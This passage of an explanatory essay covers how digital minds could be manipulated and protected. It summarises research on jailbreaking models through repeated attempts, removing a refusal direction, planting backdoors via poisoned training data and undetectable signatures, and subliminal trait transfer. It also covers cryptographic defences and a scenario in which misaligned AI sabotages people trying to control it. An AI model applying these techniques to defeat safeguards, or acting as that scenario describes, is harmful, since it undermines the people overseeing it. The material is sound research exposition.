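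This calculation assumes that some input works. If a mind would never hand over a password, whatever anyone told her, no such input exists, but she would also refuse when she had a good reason to hand it over.

It also depends on attempts being cheap. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that running one human emulation at normal speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips. With 20,000 chips at an assumed $2 an hour each, a million one-minute conversations would cost about $670 million. That expense would protect most people at first, but less so as computing got cheaper.

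Attackers can already make many attempts on an AI model. In 2024 John Hughes and colleagues sent models harmful requests up to 10,000 times each, with small random changes. At least one version succeeded for 89 percent of the requests to GPT-4o and 78 percent of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are old now, but newer ones also start each conversation with no record of earlier attempts.

The defenses that protect humans from manipulation are much weaker for digital minds. A filter could catch someone manipulating a human by adding up many small pushes in one direction. But an attacker who rewinds a digital mind to an earlier state also rewinds any filter running beside it, which erases the filter's count. Only something outside the attacker's control could keep count, which is one purpose of the cryptographic remedies that Christiano proposes.

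### Editing today's AI models

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations, and particular patterns in them correspond to particular ideas. In 2024 Anthropic found the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and turned it up to ten times its usual maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. The same year, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that in each of 13 open models, a single direction in the activations largely controlled whether the model refused a request. Removing that direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

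An attacker can also change a model without access to its code by planting documents where its developer will collect training data. In October 2025, Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a chosen phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on more than 20 times as much text, of which the planted documents made up 0.00016 percent. Gibberish is easy to notice, and the experiment didn't test whether so few documents could make subtler changes, such as altering a model's values, or affect much larger models.

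Traits can even spread from one model to another through data that has nothing to do with them, which Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) called "subliminal learning". They instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and then trained another copy of the same model on the numbers. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. In another test, the first model had learned to give malicious answers. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the second model still gave harmful answers about 10 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for models trained on numbers from ordinary models.

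A filter that checks for meaning would find nothing wrong with a list of numbers. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models didn't share a starting point, so unrelated models are much less vulnerable to each other than copies are. If digital minds learned in a similar way, an attacker could edit one copy and the others could slowly change as they learned from its ordinary work. Nobody knows whether an emulated brain would be vulnerable to this.

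### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when someone supplies the right trigger. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient test will find. Their first method uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model gives whatever answer the attacker wants when its input contains a valid signature, and otherwise behaves exactly as before. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor.

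An attacker could in principle plant a hidden backdoor in any mind that runs as software. The mind's friends could question it for years and find it unchanged, until the attacker sent a message with the right signature.

Someone who could read the code might spot the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues' second method hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has the complete model and its training data, because the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. They proved this for some simple kinds of network, not for large language models. In 2024, Goldwasser and others showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it, again in simple cases.

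Both proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. This is unproven, but much everyday encryption depends on similar assumptions. Large quantum computers would break many of today's signature schemes, but an attacker could build the first kind of backdoor using a scheme from the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The second kind relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, and some of the same standards rely on related problems. In both cases, stronger cryptography protects the attacker.

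### Whether a mind could notice

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports Anthropic's 2025 tests of whether models can detect changes to their own processing. Lindsey recorded the activations associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added them to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey told the model this might happen and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time at the best injection strength and location. They often reported the injection before writing anything about the concept, so they couldn't have inferred it from their own words.

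Later studies found that models could detect more than their answers had revealed. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen model that usually denied any injection, although its internal activations contained clear signs of one. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, with almost no increase in false alarms.

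*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Google's Gemma 3 detects injections. Some parts of the model respond to the disturbance and suppress other parts that would otherwise produce the answer "No". Removing the direction that controls refusals raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, but false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 percent. If someone tampered with one conversation in a thousand, the chance that an alarm was real would then be

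(0.001 × 0.638) / (0.001 × 0.638 + 0.999 × 0.073) ≈ 0.009,

or less than 1 percent. The unedited model's alarms would be far more trustworthy, but it would miss about nine injections in ten.

An attacker would do better than these averages suggest. Gemma detected some concepts often and others hardly ever, so an attacker could choose concepts it rarely detects. A real victim also wouldn't be warned, and detection was worse when the researchers only asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual.

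The experiments also illustrate why a mind can't rely on checking itself. Gemma's detector is part of Gemma, and if researchers can make it more sensitive, an attacker can presumably make it less so. An attacker could even plant a false explanation. When Lindsey forced the word "bread" into one of Claude's replies where it made no sense, Claude disowned it as an accident. But when Lindsey also inserted the concept of bread into Claude's earlier activations, Claude accepted the word as intentional.

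An attacker who controls the machine a digital mind runs on can tamper with any check the mind runs on itself. The attacker can change the check, the memory it compares against, or the result before the mind learns of it. A second check to guard the first has the same weakness. Extra checks still make tampering harder, because an attacker who misses one could reveal the edit. They could also catch someone with limited access, such as an outsider who can only plant documents in the training data.

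Lasting changes may be harder to notice than injections, because the mind's idea of what is normal changes too. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make risky choices, without ever describing them as risky, and it then described itself as a risk-taker. So a model can sometimes recognize a trait it gained in training, but that doesn't mean it knows somebody gave it that trait.

### Telling tampering from growth

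An outsider could compare a digital mind with an earlier copy of her. That would reveal any change, but a mind that learns changes all the time, so a change wouldn't prove tampering. An emulation could also drift through error, which is neither tampering nor growth. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that if programmers got the rules for how synapses change slightly wrong, the emulated person's emotions and personality would probably come to differ from the original's, much as people change after long exposure to a drug.

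Banning all edits would be too strict. Bostrom and Shulman note that people might want to break an addiction, keep a promise or become more patient. They worry about edits that people make under pressure from an employer, church or government, and about mistakes that remove the wish to undo them. They suggest stronger standards for informed consent, limits on some kinds of edit, and delaying permanent choices. They also propose letting earlier saved states of a mind observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it.

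Nobody can observe whether a human would have accepted an influence beforehand, but with a digital person, someone could wake a saved copy of their earlier self, explain the change and ask.

The earlier self could still be wrong. A state saved before someone turned against slavery might veto that change. If each version reviews only the next one, a series of small changes could add up to one the first version would have hated. Someone who gives 10 percent of her income to a cult might approve of giving 11, and the version who gives 11 might approve of giving 12. Asking the original version every time prevents this, but her judgment gets more out of date each year.

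Rewinding could also help a defender. Suppose a digital woman adopts a new moral view after a long conversation, and her friends suspect an attack. With her consent, they could start 100 copies from a state saved before the conversation and let each discuss the same subject with different honest people. If most of the copies reach the new view, she probably had good reasons for it. A view that an attacker produced by searching a million inputs would almost never reappear. The test would fail if the honest people shared a mistake, and it would require creating 100 people and then deciding what to do with them.

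An attacker who controls the hardware can defeat both safeguards. If the mind restored from the saved state would approve a harmful edit once in a thousand tries, an attacker who presented the edit 3,000 times in slightly different ways would have about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one approval. The attacker could then delete the record of the refusals.

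## Protecting digital minds with cryptography and trusted hardware

Whoever controls the machine a digital mind runs on can defeat any check the mind runs on itself. In *Secure homes for digital people*, Paul Christiano proposes running the mind in a form that the machine's owner can't read or usefully change. The method needs cryptography that is still far too slow, and Christiano meant it more as an enjoyable problem than as an engineering plan. But working through it helps show which attacks cryptography could ever stop.

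### Computing on hidden data

A computer normally has to decrypt a file before running a program on it, and whoever controls the computer can then read the file. Homomorphic encryption lets the computer work on the encrypted file directly. As Kun (2024) explains, adding two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum, and multiplying them gives an encryption of their product. These two operations are enough to run any program, because programs consist of logical operations on bits, which can all be built from addition and multiplication.

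The idea is easiest to see in a toy version of a 2010 scheme by Marten van Dijk, Craig Gentry and others. The secret key is an odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit, you add it to a small even number and a random multiple of 101:

1 becomes 7 × 101 + 6 + 1 = 714
0 becomes 4 × 101 + 4 + 0 = 408

To decrypt, you divide by 101 and check whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0). The sum of the two encrypted numbers is 1,122, which leaves a remainder of 11 and so decrypts to 1, the same as 1 + 0. Their product is 291,312, which leaves 28 and so decrypts to 0, the same as 1 × 0. Someone without the key could have done the addition and multiplication. But the remainders grew from 7 and 4 to 28, and decryption becomes unreliable once they would exceed 101. Real schemes are slow largely because they have to keep shrinking these remainders.

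Hiding the data also rules out shortcuts that depend on its values. Bian, Ma and colleagues (2026) stress in *SoK: Understanding Virtual Machines over Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that programs behave differently when they can't read their own data. For example, an ordinary brain simulation could skip silent neurons, but an encrypted one can't identify them.

Even with homomorphic encryption, something must decrypt a digital mind's words before people can understand them. If the host (whoever runs the machine) has the key, the host can decrypt the mind's memories too. Obfuscation could solve this by turning a program into a scrambled version that gives the same outputs but hides its workings, including any key inside it.

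In *Obfuscation* (2026), Vitalik Buterin recounts that researchers proved in 2001 that perfect obfuscation, which would reveal nothing about a program beyond its outputs, is impossible. They then turned to indistinguishability obfuscation, which ensures that if two programs always give the same outputs, nobody can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum showed that an efficient obfuscator of this kind hides as much as any obfuscator could, according to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026). This doesn't guarantee that every secret in a program is safe, so each use needs its own proof. Christiano left the proof for digital minds as "an easy exercise for the reader", though he jokingly acknowledged that it might not be easy.

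### The mind and its home

Christiano starts by writing a simple program called the "home", a virtual house that its occupant controls completely. The occupant decides whether and how to hear a message, perhaps by having the sender appear in the room. She can visit worlds on other people's servers, but she sets limits on what they can make her feel and can leave at once. She can also pause herself for as long as she likes.

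Christiano then proposes obfuscating the mind and her home together, distributing the result and destroying any unprotected copies. Protecting the mind alone would let an attacker invent her surroundings. With the home inside the obfuscated program, the host can only pass messages in or withhold them, and the mind can use her private computers to check who signed them.

Standard obfuscation applies to circuits, which take an input, give an output and stop. A mind keeps going, so Christiano obfuscates a controller that advances her by one step at a time. If *S*ₜ is her state at step *t*, an unprotected mind would run as

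(*S*ₜ₊₁, output) = *C*(*S*ₜ, input),

where *C* is the program for the mind and home. The host stores only an encrypted, signed version of each state. At every step, the controller uses a key hidden inside it to do the following:

1. Verify the signature on the stored state, and stop if it is invalid.
2. Decrypt the state.
3. Apply *C* to the state and the new input.
4. Encrypt and sign the new state.
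5. Return the new state and the output to the host.

If the host changes even one bit of her stored state, the signature no longer matches and the controller won't run it. The host can't read a memory, edit a value or install a belief. *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) studies how to directly obfuscate programs with unlimited input, which might eventually make the step-by-step construction unnecessary.

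### The cost of a protected second

Christiano estimated that obfuscation would slow a computation by a factor closer to ten billion than to ten. The table applies several slowdowns to an emulation that needs 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, so that an hour of experience costs $40,000 without protection.

| Slowdown | Time to run one second of experience | Cost of one hour of experience |
|---|---|---|
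| 2 | 2 seconds | $80,000 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | $40 million |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | $400 million |
| 10 billion | 317 years | $400 trillion |

We can avoid the last row by obfuscating very little. Christiano suggested that most of the computation could run under homomorphic encryption, with a small obfuscated controller verifying and decrypting the results. He guessed that homomorphic encryption would eventually slow a program down 100 to 1,000 times. Another possibility is to have an untrusted computer do the work and prove that it did so correctly, which might take 2 to 100 times as much computation as the work itself. The proof wouldn't keep her thoughts private, but there may be ways to do that with little extra computation, since only the state of the brain has to be hidden, not the fact that the computer is simulating one. Christiano would not have been surprised by a total overhead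 of a factor of two, but he also thought 10 or 10,000 quite plausible.

In 2026, homomorphic encryption is useful for small jobs. *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026) describes a Google tool that converts ordinary programs to run on encrypted data. The tool's showcase examples are four small machine-learning models.

Obfuscation is much further behind. In *Obfuscation (Part II)*, Buterin reports that the most conservative schemes would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. Even if the original program took one second, the obfuscated version would be more than 4 × 10¹⁷ times slower, a slowdown over 40 million times worse than Christiano's figure. A newer scheme, Diamond iO, has a smaller, "planetary" overhead, but it is still infeasible and relies on less tested assumptions.

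*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) estimates that its scheme makes one very slow step at least 2¹¹⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁵) times faster. The remaining work now takes nearly all the running time. PSE's *Machina iO*, a roadmap for making the scheme practical, set a 2026 target of obfuscating programs that accept 64 bits of input, or eight letters of plain text.

Theoretical progress has been faster. In some early schemes, doubling the length of a program made the output about 1,900 times larger, and a later improvement cut this to 32 times. In one recent scheme, the output only slightly more than doubles, provided that the proofs the scheme requires stay short. But a scheme that scales well can still be far too slow to use, because even a short program may require an enormous amount of computation.

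### Keeping to one timeline

Even perfect obfuscation wouldn't stop a host from rewinding the mind and trying new inputs until one produces the desired response. Every state the host has stored carries a valid signature, and the controller has no memory between steps except what the host gives it, so it can't distinguish last year's state from today's. To prevent rewinding, the controller must rely on something the host can't copy or reset.

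Christiano's simplest answer is a small tamper-resistant chip with its own secret key and a counter. To give the mind an input *x* at step *k*, the host must have the chip sign the pair (*x*, *k*), and the chip then adds one to its counter. The controller accepts only inputs that carry the chip's signature and the right step number. Since the chip never signs two inputs for the same step, the host can't go back and try a different input for that step. The chip can be cheap and slow because the brain simulation runs elsewhere. If the woman wants a second copy of herself, she can authorize another chip after checking the manufacturer's signature on its key.

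This leaves a small gap, because the host can save an old state together with its signed input and run that step again. The mind would do exactly what she did before, so an attacker would learn nothing, but a cruel host could make her relive her worst day repeatedly.

The chip also makes backups nearly useless, as one reader of Christiano's post pointed out. If a fire destroyed her current state, her friends could restore last month's copy only by replaying every signed input she had received since. A hostile host wouldn't give them those inputs. Letting the old copy accept new inputs instead would be a rewind, which the chip is meant to block. The scheme would therefore need an exception for emergencies, and an attacker might fake one.

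Christiano's next scheme uses simpler devices. Each contains two secrets and will reveal either one, but never both. One secret is a trusted manufacturer's signature on the device's serial number followed by 0, and the other is its signature on the serial number followed by 1. The mind begins with a list of 100 devices. To advance her, the host supplies an input and the serial numbers of 100 fresh devices for the next step. The controller uses a hash function to turn all this data into an unpredictable string of 100 bits. Each bit determines which secret the corresponding device must reveal. If the host later tries a different input, the new string will almost certainly differ in at least one position, where the device has already revealed the wrong secret.

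A hundred devices are probably too few. An attacker who can vary both inputs could expect to find two with the same string after about 2⁵⁰ (10¹⁵) tries, which is well within reach of today's computers. With 256 devices, it would take about 2¹²⁸ tries, which is far beyond them. At 100 devices per input and one input a minute, the scheme would also use up 144,000 devices a day.

The last scheme relies on quantum physics instead of a trusted manufacturer. A quantum computer can hold a superposition, a combination of two values that collapses to one when measured. In Christiano's version, the host's quantum computer holds 100 such pairs. The host can measure one value from each pair, but finding both would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard. Before each step, the controller makes the quantum computer change these pairs irreversibly and prove it. Christiano gave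 this at least 85 percent odds of working after some new ideas and analysis. Researchers now study a closely related tool, the one-shot signature, in which a quantum key can sign only one message.

The quantum scheme fails if an attacker can run the entire home in superposition, because the attacker can then undo the whole process. Christiano expects that quantum computers will eventually be large enough to do this.

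Another reader suggested a public blockchain, a shared record that is very hard for any one person to rewrite. The mind would post a fingerprint of her state, wait for many new entries, and refuse to continue if other copies had posted too often. But the host controls what she sees and could show her an old version of the record extended with forged entries. In some designs, forging those entries would take a great deal of computing power.

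### Where the protection ends

The scheme protects only copies made after it starts. Whoever scans a brain or trains an AI has the unprotected code first, and a single leaked file would let an attacker bypass the cryptography. The single-timeline schemes have the same weakness. In the quantum version, someone with a copy from before the setup could make many more and give each its own valid secret.

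The home's software could also have flaws. An attacker can send it trillions of malicious messages, looking for one that makes it reveal her code. Christiano thought this attack would succeed with modern software engineering unless the home was extremely simple, but he expected secure software to be easier to build in the long run than fast enough cryptography.

She might also give up the code herself. Nothing in the scheme prevents a visitor from persuading her to, and if she can do anything in her home, she can publish her own mind. Christiano suggested that she might deny herself the ability to inspect her code. This is another form of self-binding, and it works better here than for humans because software can make the forbidden action impossible, but it wouldn't protect her other secrets or her values.

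One reader worried that an attacker without access to a digital mind's code could train a model on the mind's conversations and rewind that model instead of the mind itself. Imitations of individuals have been rough so far, but every message the mind sends would improve the imitation. The reader suggested passing the mind's words through software that removes traces of its personality, though this would make close friendships harder to keep.

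Whoever hosts a digital mind can always switch her off or block her messages. One reader objected that blocking her messages would amount to solitary confinement in a comfortable house. Someone replied in the comments that the protections should make her useless to an attacker, who would then have no reason to run her. That would deter an attacker who wants to profit from captive minds, but not one who wants to get rid of her.

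She also couldn't easily invite friends in. If a friend lived inside her home under separate protection, the slowdowns would multiply, so a thousandfold slowdown would become a millionfold one. Christiano thought two people would do better to stay in their own homes and share a call that feels like being in the same room. Encryption would keep a host who controlled the connection from listening in or impersonating either of them.

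### The cryptographic discoveries of 2026

These protections all assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, and AI has become good at testing such assumptions. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses that nobody had publicly reported in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that a British official called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat. The US National Security Agency had already urged operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up their move to newer standards (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

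The announcement doesn't imply that anyone has broken homomorphic encryption or obfuscation. According to the companies, the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards, some of which depend on lattices, as most homomorphic encryption does. The announcement could matter more for trusted hardware, because many security chips still use older signature schemes, and outsiders can't tell whether those schemes are among the weak ones. Anyone who could forge the counter chip's signature could rewind the mind.

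A separate discovery is more relevant to Christiano's scheme. In November, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices, whose regularities make cryptography faster. Its running time grows far more slowly with lattice size than cryptographers had thought possible. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) concludes that two well-known structured lattice problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers. Practical homomorphic encryption commonly relies on the hardness of one of them.

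The attack is far from practical. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the current standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) advises people who already use those standards to do nothing for now. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and its other results strengthened the case for them. But they are less efficient, so choosing them for safety would make a protected mind even slower.

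The security of obfuscation was already less certain. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) point out that every lattice-based candidate relies on new, nonstandard assumptions, and that researchers have already broken many of these. It is still unknown whether any obfuscation can resist quantum computers.

AI has helped defenders too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, before any production system depended on it. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at finding such weaknesses, unless it undermines all the hard problems or we turn out to live in "Minicrypt". Cryptographers use that name for a world where people who already share a secret can encrypt messages, but public-key cryptography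 is impossible. Christiano's home would also be impossible in that world, because both homomorphic encryption and useful obfuscation can be turned into public-key encryption.

A digital mind would also need its encryption to last unusually long, because an attacker could save encrypted copies of it and decrypt and run them years later if the scheme is broken. A bank can make stolen passwords useless by issuing new ones, but moving a digital mind to a stronger scheme wouldn't protect the copies already taken.

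### Simpler protections

Christiano's "plan A" was for people to keep physical control of the machines they run on. He suspected that many would still end up on someone else's infrastructure, because they would want to run close together to talk at a reasonable speed. Early emulations would also need thousands of chips, which few people could afford or guard.

Remote attestation is another way to use a machine that belongs to somebody else, and it slows a mind down far less than homomorphic encryption does. A secure chip encrypts the memory it uses and signs a description of the program it is running, with a key that its manufacturer has certified. The mind's friends can check the signature before sending her there. However, this relies on the chip keeping secrets from the person who has it. *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* acknowledges that people have broken many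 secure hardware designs. In 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems with equipment costing under $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, which a hostile host always has.

The same essay suggests dividing the computation among several hosts so that none of them learns what it contains. An attacker would then have to corrupt several hosts, perhaps in different countries, but the hosts would have to communicate constantly, which would slow the mind down.

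| Protection | Against reading and editing | Against rewinding | Against switching off | Whom she must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owning the machine | Works until someone breaks in | Works until someone breaks in | Works until someone breaks in | The machine's makers |
| Remote attestation | Works unless the host breaks the chip | Needs a counter the host can't reset | None | The chip's maker |
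| Several hosts | Works unless enough of them collude | Works unless enough of them collude | Needs spare hosts | Enough of the hosts |
| Obfuscated home | Works if the cryptography and software hold | None | None | Whoever made the first copy |
| Obfuscated home with a counter | Works if the cryptography and software hold | Works except for exact repeats | None | The first copy's maker and the chip's maker |
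| Law | Deters | Deters | Deters | Courts and inspectors |

Remote attestation with a counter is the most realistic of these protections for a mind on rented hardware. It would stop a dishonest employee working remotely, but not a government that could attack the hardware in a laboratory. Christiano expected full cryptographic protection to remain too expensive for most digital people. He hoped they would be safe anyway, mainly because they could trust whoever ran the infrastructure.

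Law is the only entry in the table that gives a host she depends on a reason to keep her running. One of Christiano's readers proposed an outside agency that would regularly check on everyone and punish hosts who couldn't show that the people in their care were running. Cryptography would make these checks easier. The agency could send her a random number, and she could sign it from inside her home along with a report on how the host was treating her. The host could block the report but not forge it, and a missing report would be grounds for an inspection.

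## Whether mental autonomy can last at technological maturity

A law or a secure chip that protects a mind for fifty years may still fail within a thousand. This matters little to people who live to eighty, but digital minds could live much longer, and so might humans if medicine ended aging. At technological maturity, neither attackers nor defenders could expect a new invention to give them an advantage. Whether people kept control of their beliefs and values would then depend on how often attacks succeeded and whether victims ever recovered.

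### Two arguments about the long run

An attacker can capture a mind much as he might capture a filter, by gaining lasting control over it. Pessimists think this will eventually happen to nearly everyone, for three reasons:

1. Attackers can keep trying, and they need to succeed only once.
2. Nobody can quickly repair a weakness in a biological mind.
3. A captured mind no longer wants to be free, so it stays captured.

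Optimists think people can keep the danger low for as long as they like:

1. Defenders choose who and what can reach them.
2. Their AI helpers can be as capable as the attacker's.
3. They can redesign their own minds or slow down their exposure to new influences.

Defenders can make repeated manipulation attempts expensive. Paul Christiano expects that attackers usually won't be able to force someone to see a message, and that strangers who want a person's attention will have to leave a deposit or accept legal liability. Suppose one manipulative message in 10,000 works, each message requires a $100 deposit, and manipulators forfeit the deposit half the time. An attacker would then lose about $500,000 for every success. That would deter attacks on most people, but probably not on a president.

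Slow repair is also less of a handicap than it seems. Nobody can send an update to eight billion brains, but people can often compensate for a weakness with something outside the brain, such as a filter or a compulsory waiting period.

The point that captured minds don't want to be freed is harder to answer. Allan Brooks gave up his mathematical delusion and Derek Black left white nationalism because someone outside got through to them, and an attacker who controlled their communications could have prevented that. Death has also limited capture so far, because attackers have to win over each new generation. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, points out that this limit would disappear if people stopped dying, in which case the elders who set a church's rules in 2025 could still be enforcing them in 3025.

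The optimists' premises have gaps too. People need good judgment to choose whom to listen to, and an earlier message may have damaged that judgment. Capable helpers may also arrive too late. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) argues that people could resist a superhuman persuader if they had many independent sources of information and a loyal AI on their own device, even one slightly weaker than the persuader. He thinks that in an emergency it might be enough to protect politicians, civil servants and a few people in key companies.

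Vitalik Buterin was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. Kokotajlo, its lead author, replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that in the bad ending nobody learns in time how to make AI loyal to anyone, and the leading AI may sabotage those who try. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. Gemini did help Brooks out of such a delusion, but only because he thought to ask it.

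Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about the years before maturity. If loyal AI helpers are widespread before anyone has a much stronger AI, the helpers have a good chance of lasting. Otherwise, people may lose their mental autonomy long before technology matures.

### A risk of 1 percent per century

Suppose a community has a 1 percent chance of irreversible capture each century. Its chance of still being free after *n* centuries is

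0.99^*n*,

which is 37 percent after 10,000 years and about 1 in 23,000 after 100,000 years. A small risk that never shrinks leads to almost certain capture, but the result is very different if the risk falls.

| Risk of capture | Chance of being free after 10,000 years | Chance after 1 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent every century | 37% | About 2 in 10⁴⁴ |
| 1 percent in the first century, 1/2 percent in the second, 1/3 percent in the third, and so on | 95% | 91% |
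| 1 percent in the first century, then half as much each century | 98% | 98% |

If the risk halves each century, the community's risks over all time add up to only 2 percent, so it will probably stay free forever. In the middle row, the risks add up without limit, but so slowly that the chance of still being free would stay above 50 percent for far longer than the present age of the universe.

The calculation also assumes that nobody ever recovers. If attackers capture a fraction *c* of free communities each century and a fraction *r* of captured ones escape, the share that is free eventually settles at

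*r* / (*r* + *c*).

With *c* at 1 percent and *r* at 10 percent, about 91 percent of communities are free at any time. If only one captured community in a thousand escapes each century, the share falls to 9 percent. Making capture reversible may therefore be as valuable as preventing it.

The risk would fall if minds had a limited number of weaknesses and defenders repaired each one they found. Technological maturity would help, because attackers would stop inventing new kinds of attack. Distance would also help, because an attacker 1,000 light-years away would wait 2,000 years for each reply. That allows only five exchanges in 10,000 years, which is hardly enough to learn what works on the target.

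Buterin expects defenders to win in software, because programmers will eventually use AI to find the bugs before they release the code. He makes an exception for flaws that exist because human intentions are complicated and hard to model. He doesn't think this exception covers the systems that keep people alive. It does seem to cover minds, because nobody has a specification of what a person ought to value that a mind could be checked against, as programmers can check code.

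The risk could stay constant if minds kept developing new weaknesses. People who keep learning will encounter ideas that nobody has tested on minds like theirs, and every child is a new target.

A falling risk can also be misleading, because the average can fall without any community getting better at defending itself. Suppose half of all communities face a 2 percent risk of losing their autonomy each century and the other half face none. The average risk starts at 1 percent, but after 10,000 years it is only about 0.2 percent among those still free, because most of the vulnerable ones have already lost their autonomy. Some of the survivors may have stopped listening to anyone long ago, as Wei Dai feared when he argued that manipulation favors people who are certain of their values.

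Nobody has measured any of these rates. In a debate with Dai, another AI safety researcher put the chance that AI persuasion permanently ruins humanity's future at about 1 in 1,000, assuming a 10 percent chance that misaligned AI does so. Dai thought the two dangers were much closer in size, which implies 2 to 10 percent on the same assumption. The other researcher pointed out that for AI persuasion to ruin the future, people must choose to use AI to manipulate each other, the manipulation must beat the defenses, and the damage must be permanent. That is a fair reason for a lower number, but it is weaker over thousands of years because each of these things has many more chances to happen.

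Most of the gap between the two dangers came from other considerations. The researcher expected to find 10 to 300 other risks about as plausible as persuasion, and they can't all be likely. The estimate also counts only catastrophes that solving persuasion would have prevented, and a society that coordinated badly enough for persuasion to ruin it would probably have suffered another catastrophe anyway. That lowers the value of working on persuasion but doesn't reduce the danger to people's minds.

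### Thinking while machines compete

Christiano's main suggestion for slowing people's exposure, made in *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, is to give people time and safety to deliberate without falling behind. Competition, in his sense, includes making money, running political campaigns, advertising and fighting wars. It pushes people toward whatever beliefs and habits help them win, even ones they would not choose on reflection.

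In his example, two people, Alice and Bob, could agree to stop competing until they have worked out what they want, but each would have to give up any economic growth that might later be an advantage. Instead, each could hand the competition to AI systems, which would earn money, fight if necessary and keep their owner safe. Alice and Bob could then think for as long as they liked and afterward tell the AIs how to use their gains. If the AIs are good enough, neither person loses influence by thinking slowly. If the AIs are misaligned, they will pursue their own goals and compete with their owners as well.

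Persuasion doesn't fit neatly into either category. Alice and Bob need to talk because each knows things the other doesn't and they have to settle their disagreements. But talking also gives each a chance to mislead the other, and a reason to become smarter quickly, perhaps by relying on an AI they don't fully trust, to avoid losing the argument. *Risks from AI persuasion* raises the related concern that people might solve alignment in a narrow sense and still lack the philosophical skill to keep persuasion from spoiling their reflection.

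Christiano has no clean solution to this. One of his suggestions is that Alice and Bob separate, think independently for what could be a very long time, and then meet again. While apart, they could still trade, but they couldn't really learn from each other.

Alice and Bob might still not trust each other when they met again. Bob might have decided while they were apart to manipulate Alice, and at first he would act just as he would if he were honest. Christiano mentions some exotic remedies, such as sharing detailed records of what happened during the separation, or each joining a new community built for the purpose, whose origins everyone can check. The records would help only if Bob couldn't forge them, and at technological maturity he could probably forge nearly anything that cryptography didn't protect. Agreeing on rules against manipulation before separating seems more promising, because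 neither side would yet know which of them would be better at manipulating the other.

Waiting is also risky because Alice will have less reason to compromise if she becomes far more powerful while they deliberate. They could agree early not to find out who is winning until they have reached a settlement, though their AIs would have to keep that information from them.

Delaying the settlement of space in order to think would itself waste very little. Christiano guesses that the delay loses about a billionth of the value of space per year, so 10,000 years of thinking would lose 0.001 percent. But if people faced a 1 percent risk of capture each century while they thought, the same 10,000 years would carry a 63 percent chance of disaster, so thinking slowly is a good idea only if the risk of capture is very low.

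### What competition now corrects

Christiano also worries that his plan would remove a useful check. Today a community that reasons badly tends to lose money, members or wars. If AIs protected its wealth regardless of what it believed, the community could reach insane conclusions and then spend enormous resources acting on them. He would like to keep some harmless kinds of competition, such as countries competing to be good places to live.

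Dai thinks the problem may be much worse. He argues that modern standards of reasoning came largely from the European Enlightenment and spread through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to become as rich. Without that pressure, standards might drift the way fashions in clothing do, since people often hold beliefs partly to signal which group they belong to. New technology can also damage these standards unintentionally. Dai guessed that bad deliberation would easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value.

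Christiano's guess was about 20 percent. He attributed half of that to mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and the other half to harder problems that competition mostly wouldn't solve. He thought competition might prevent up to half of the avoidable mistakes. He expected the avoidable losses to come mainly from people locking in a view too early, so he favored restricting some of the binding commitments that AI will make possible.

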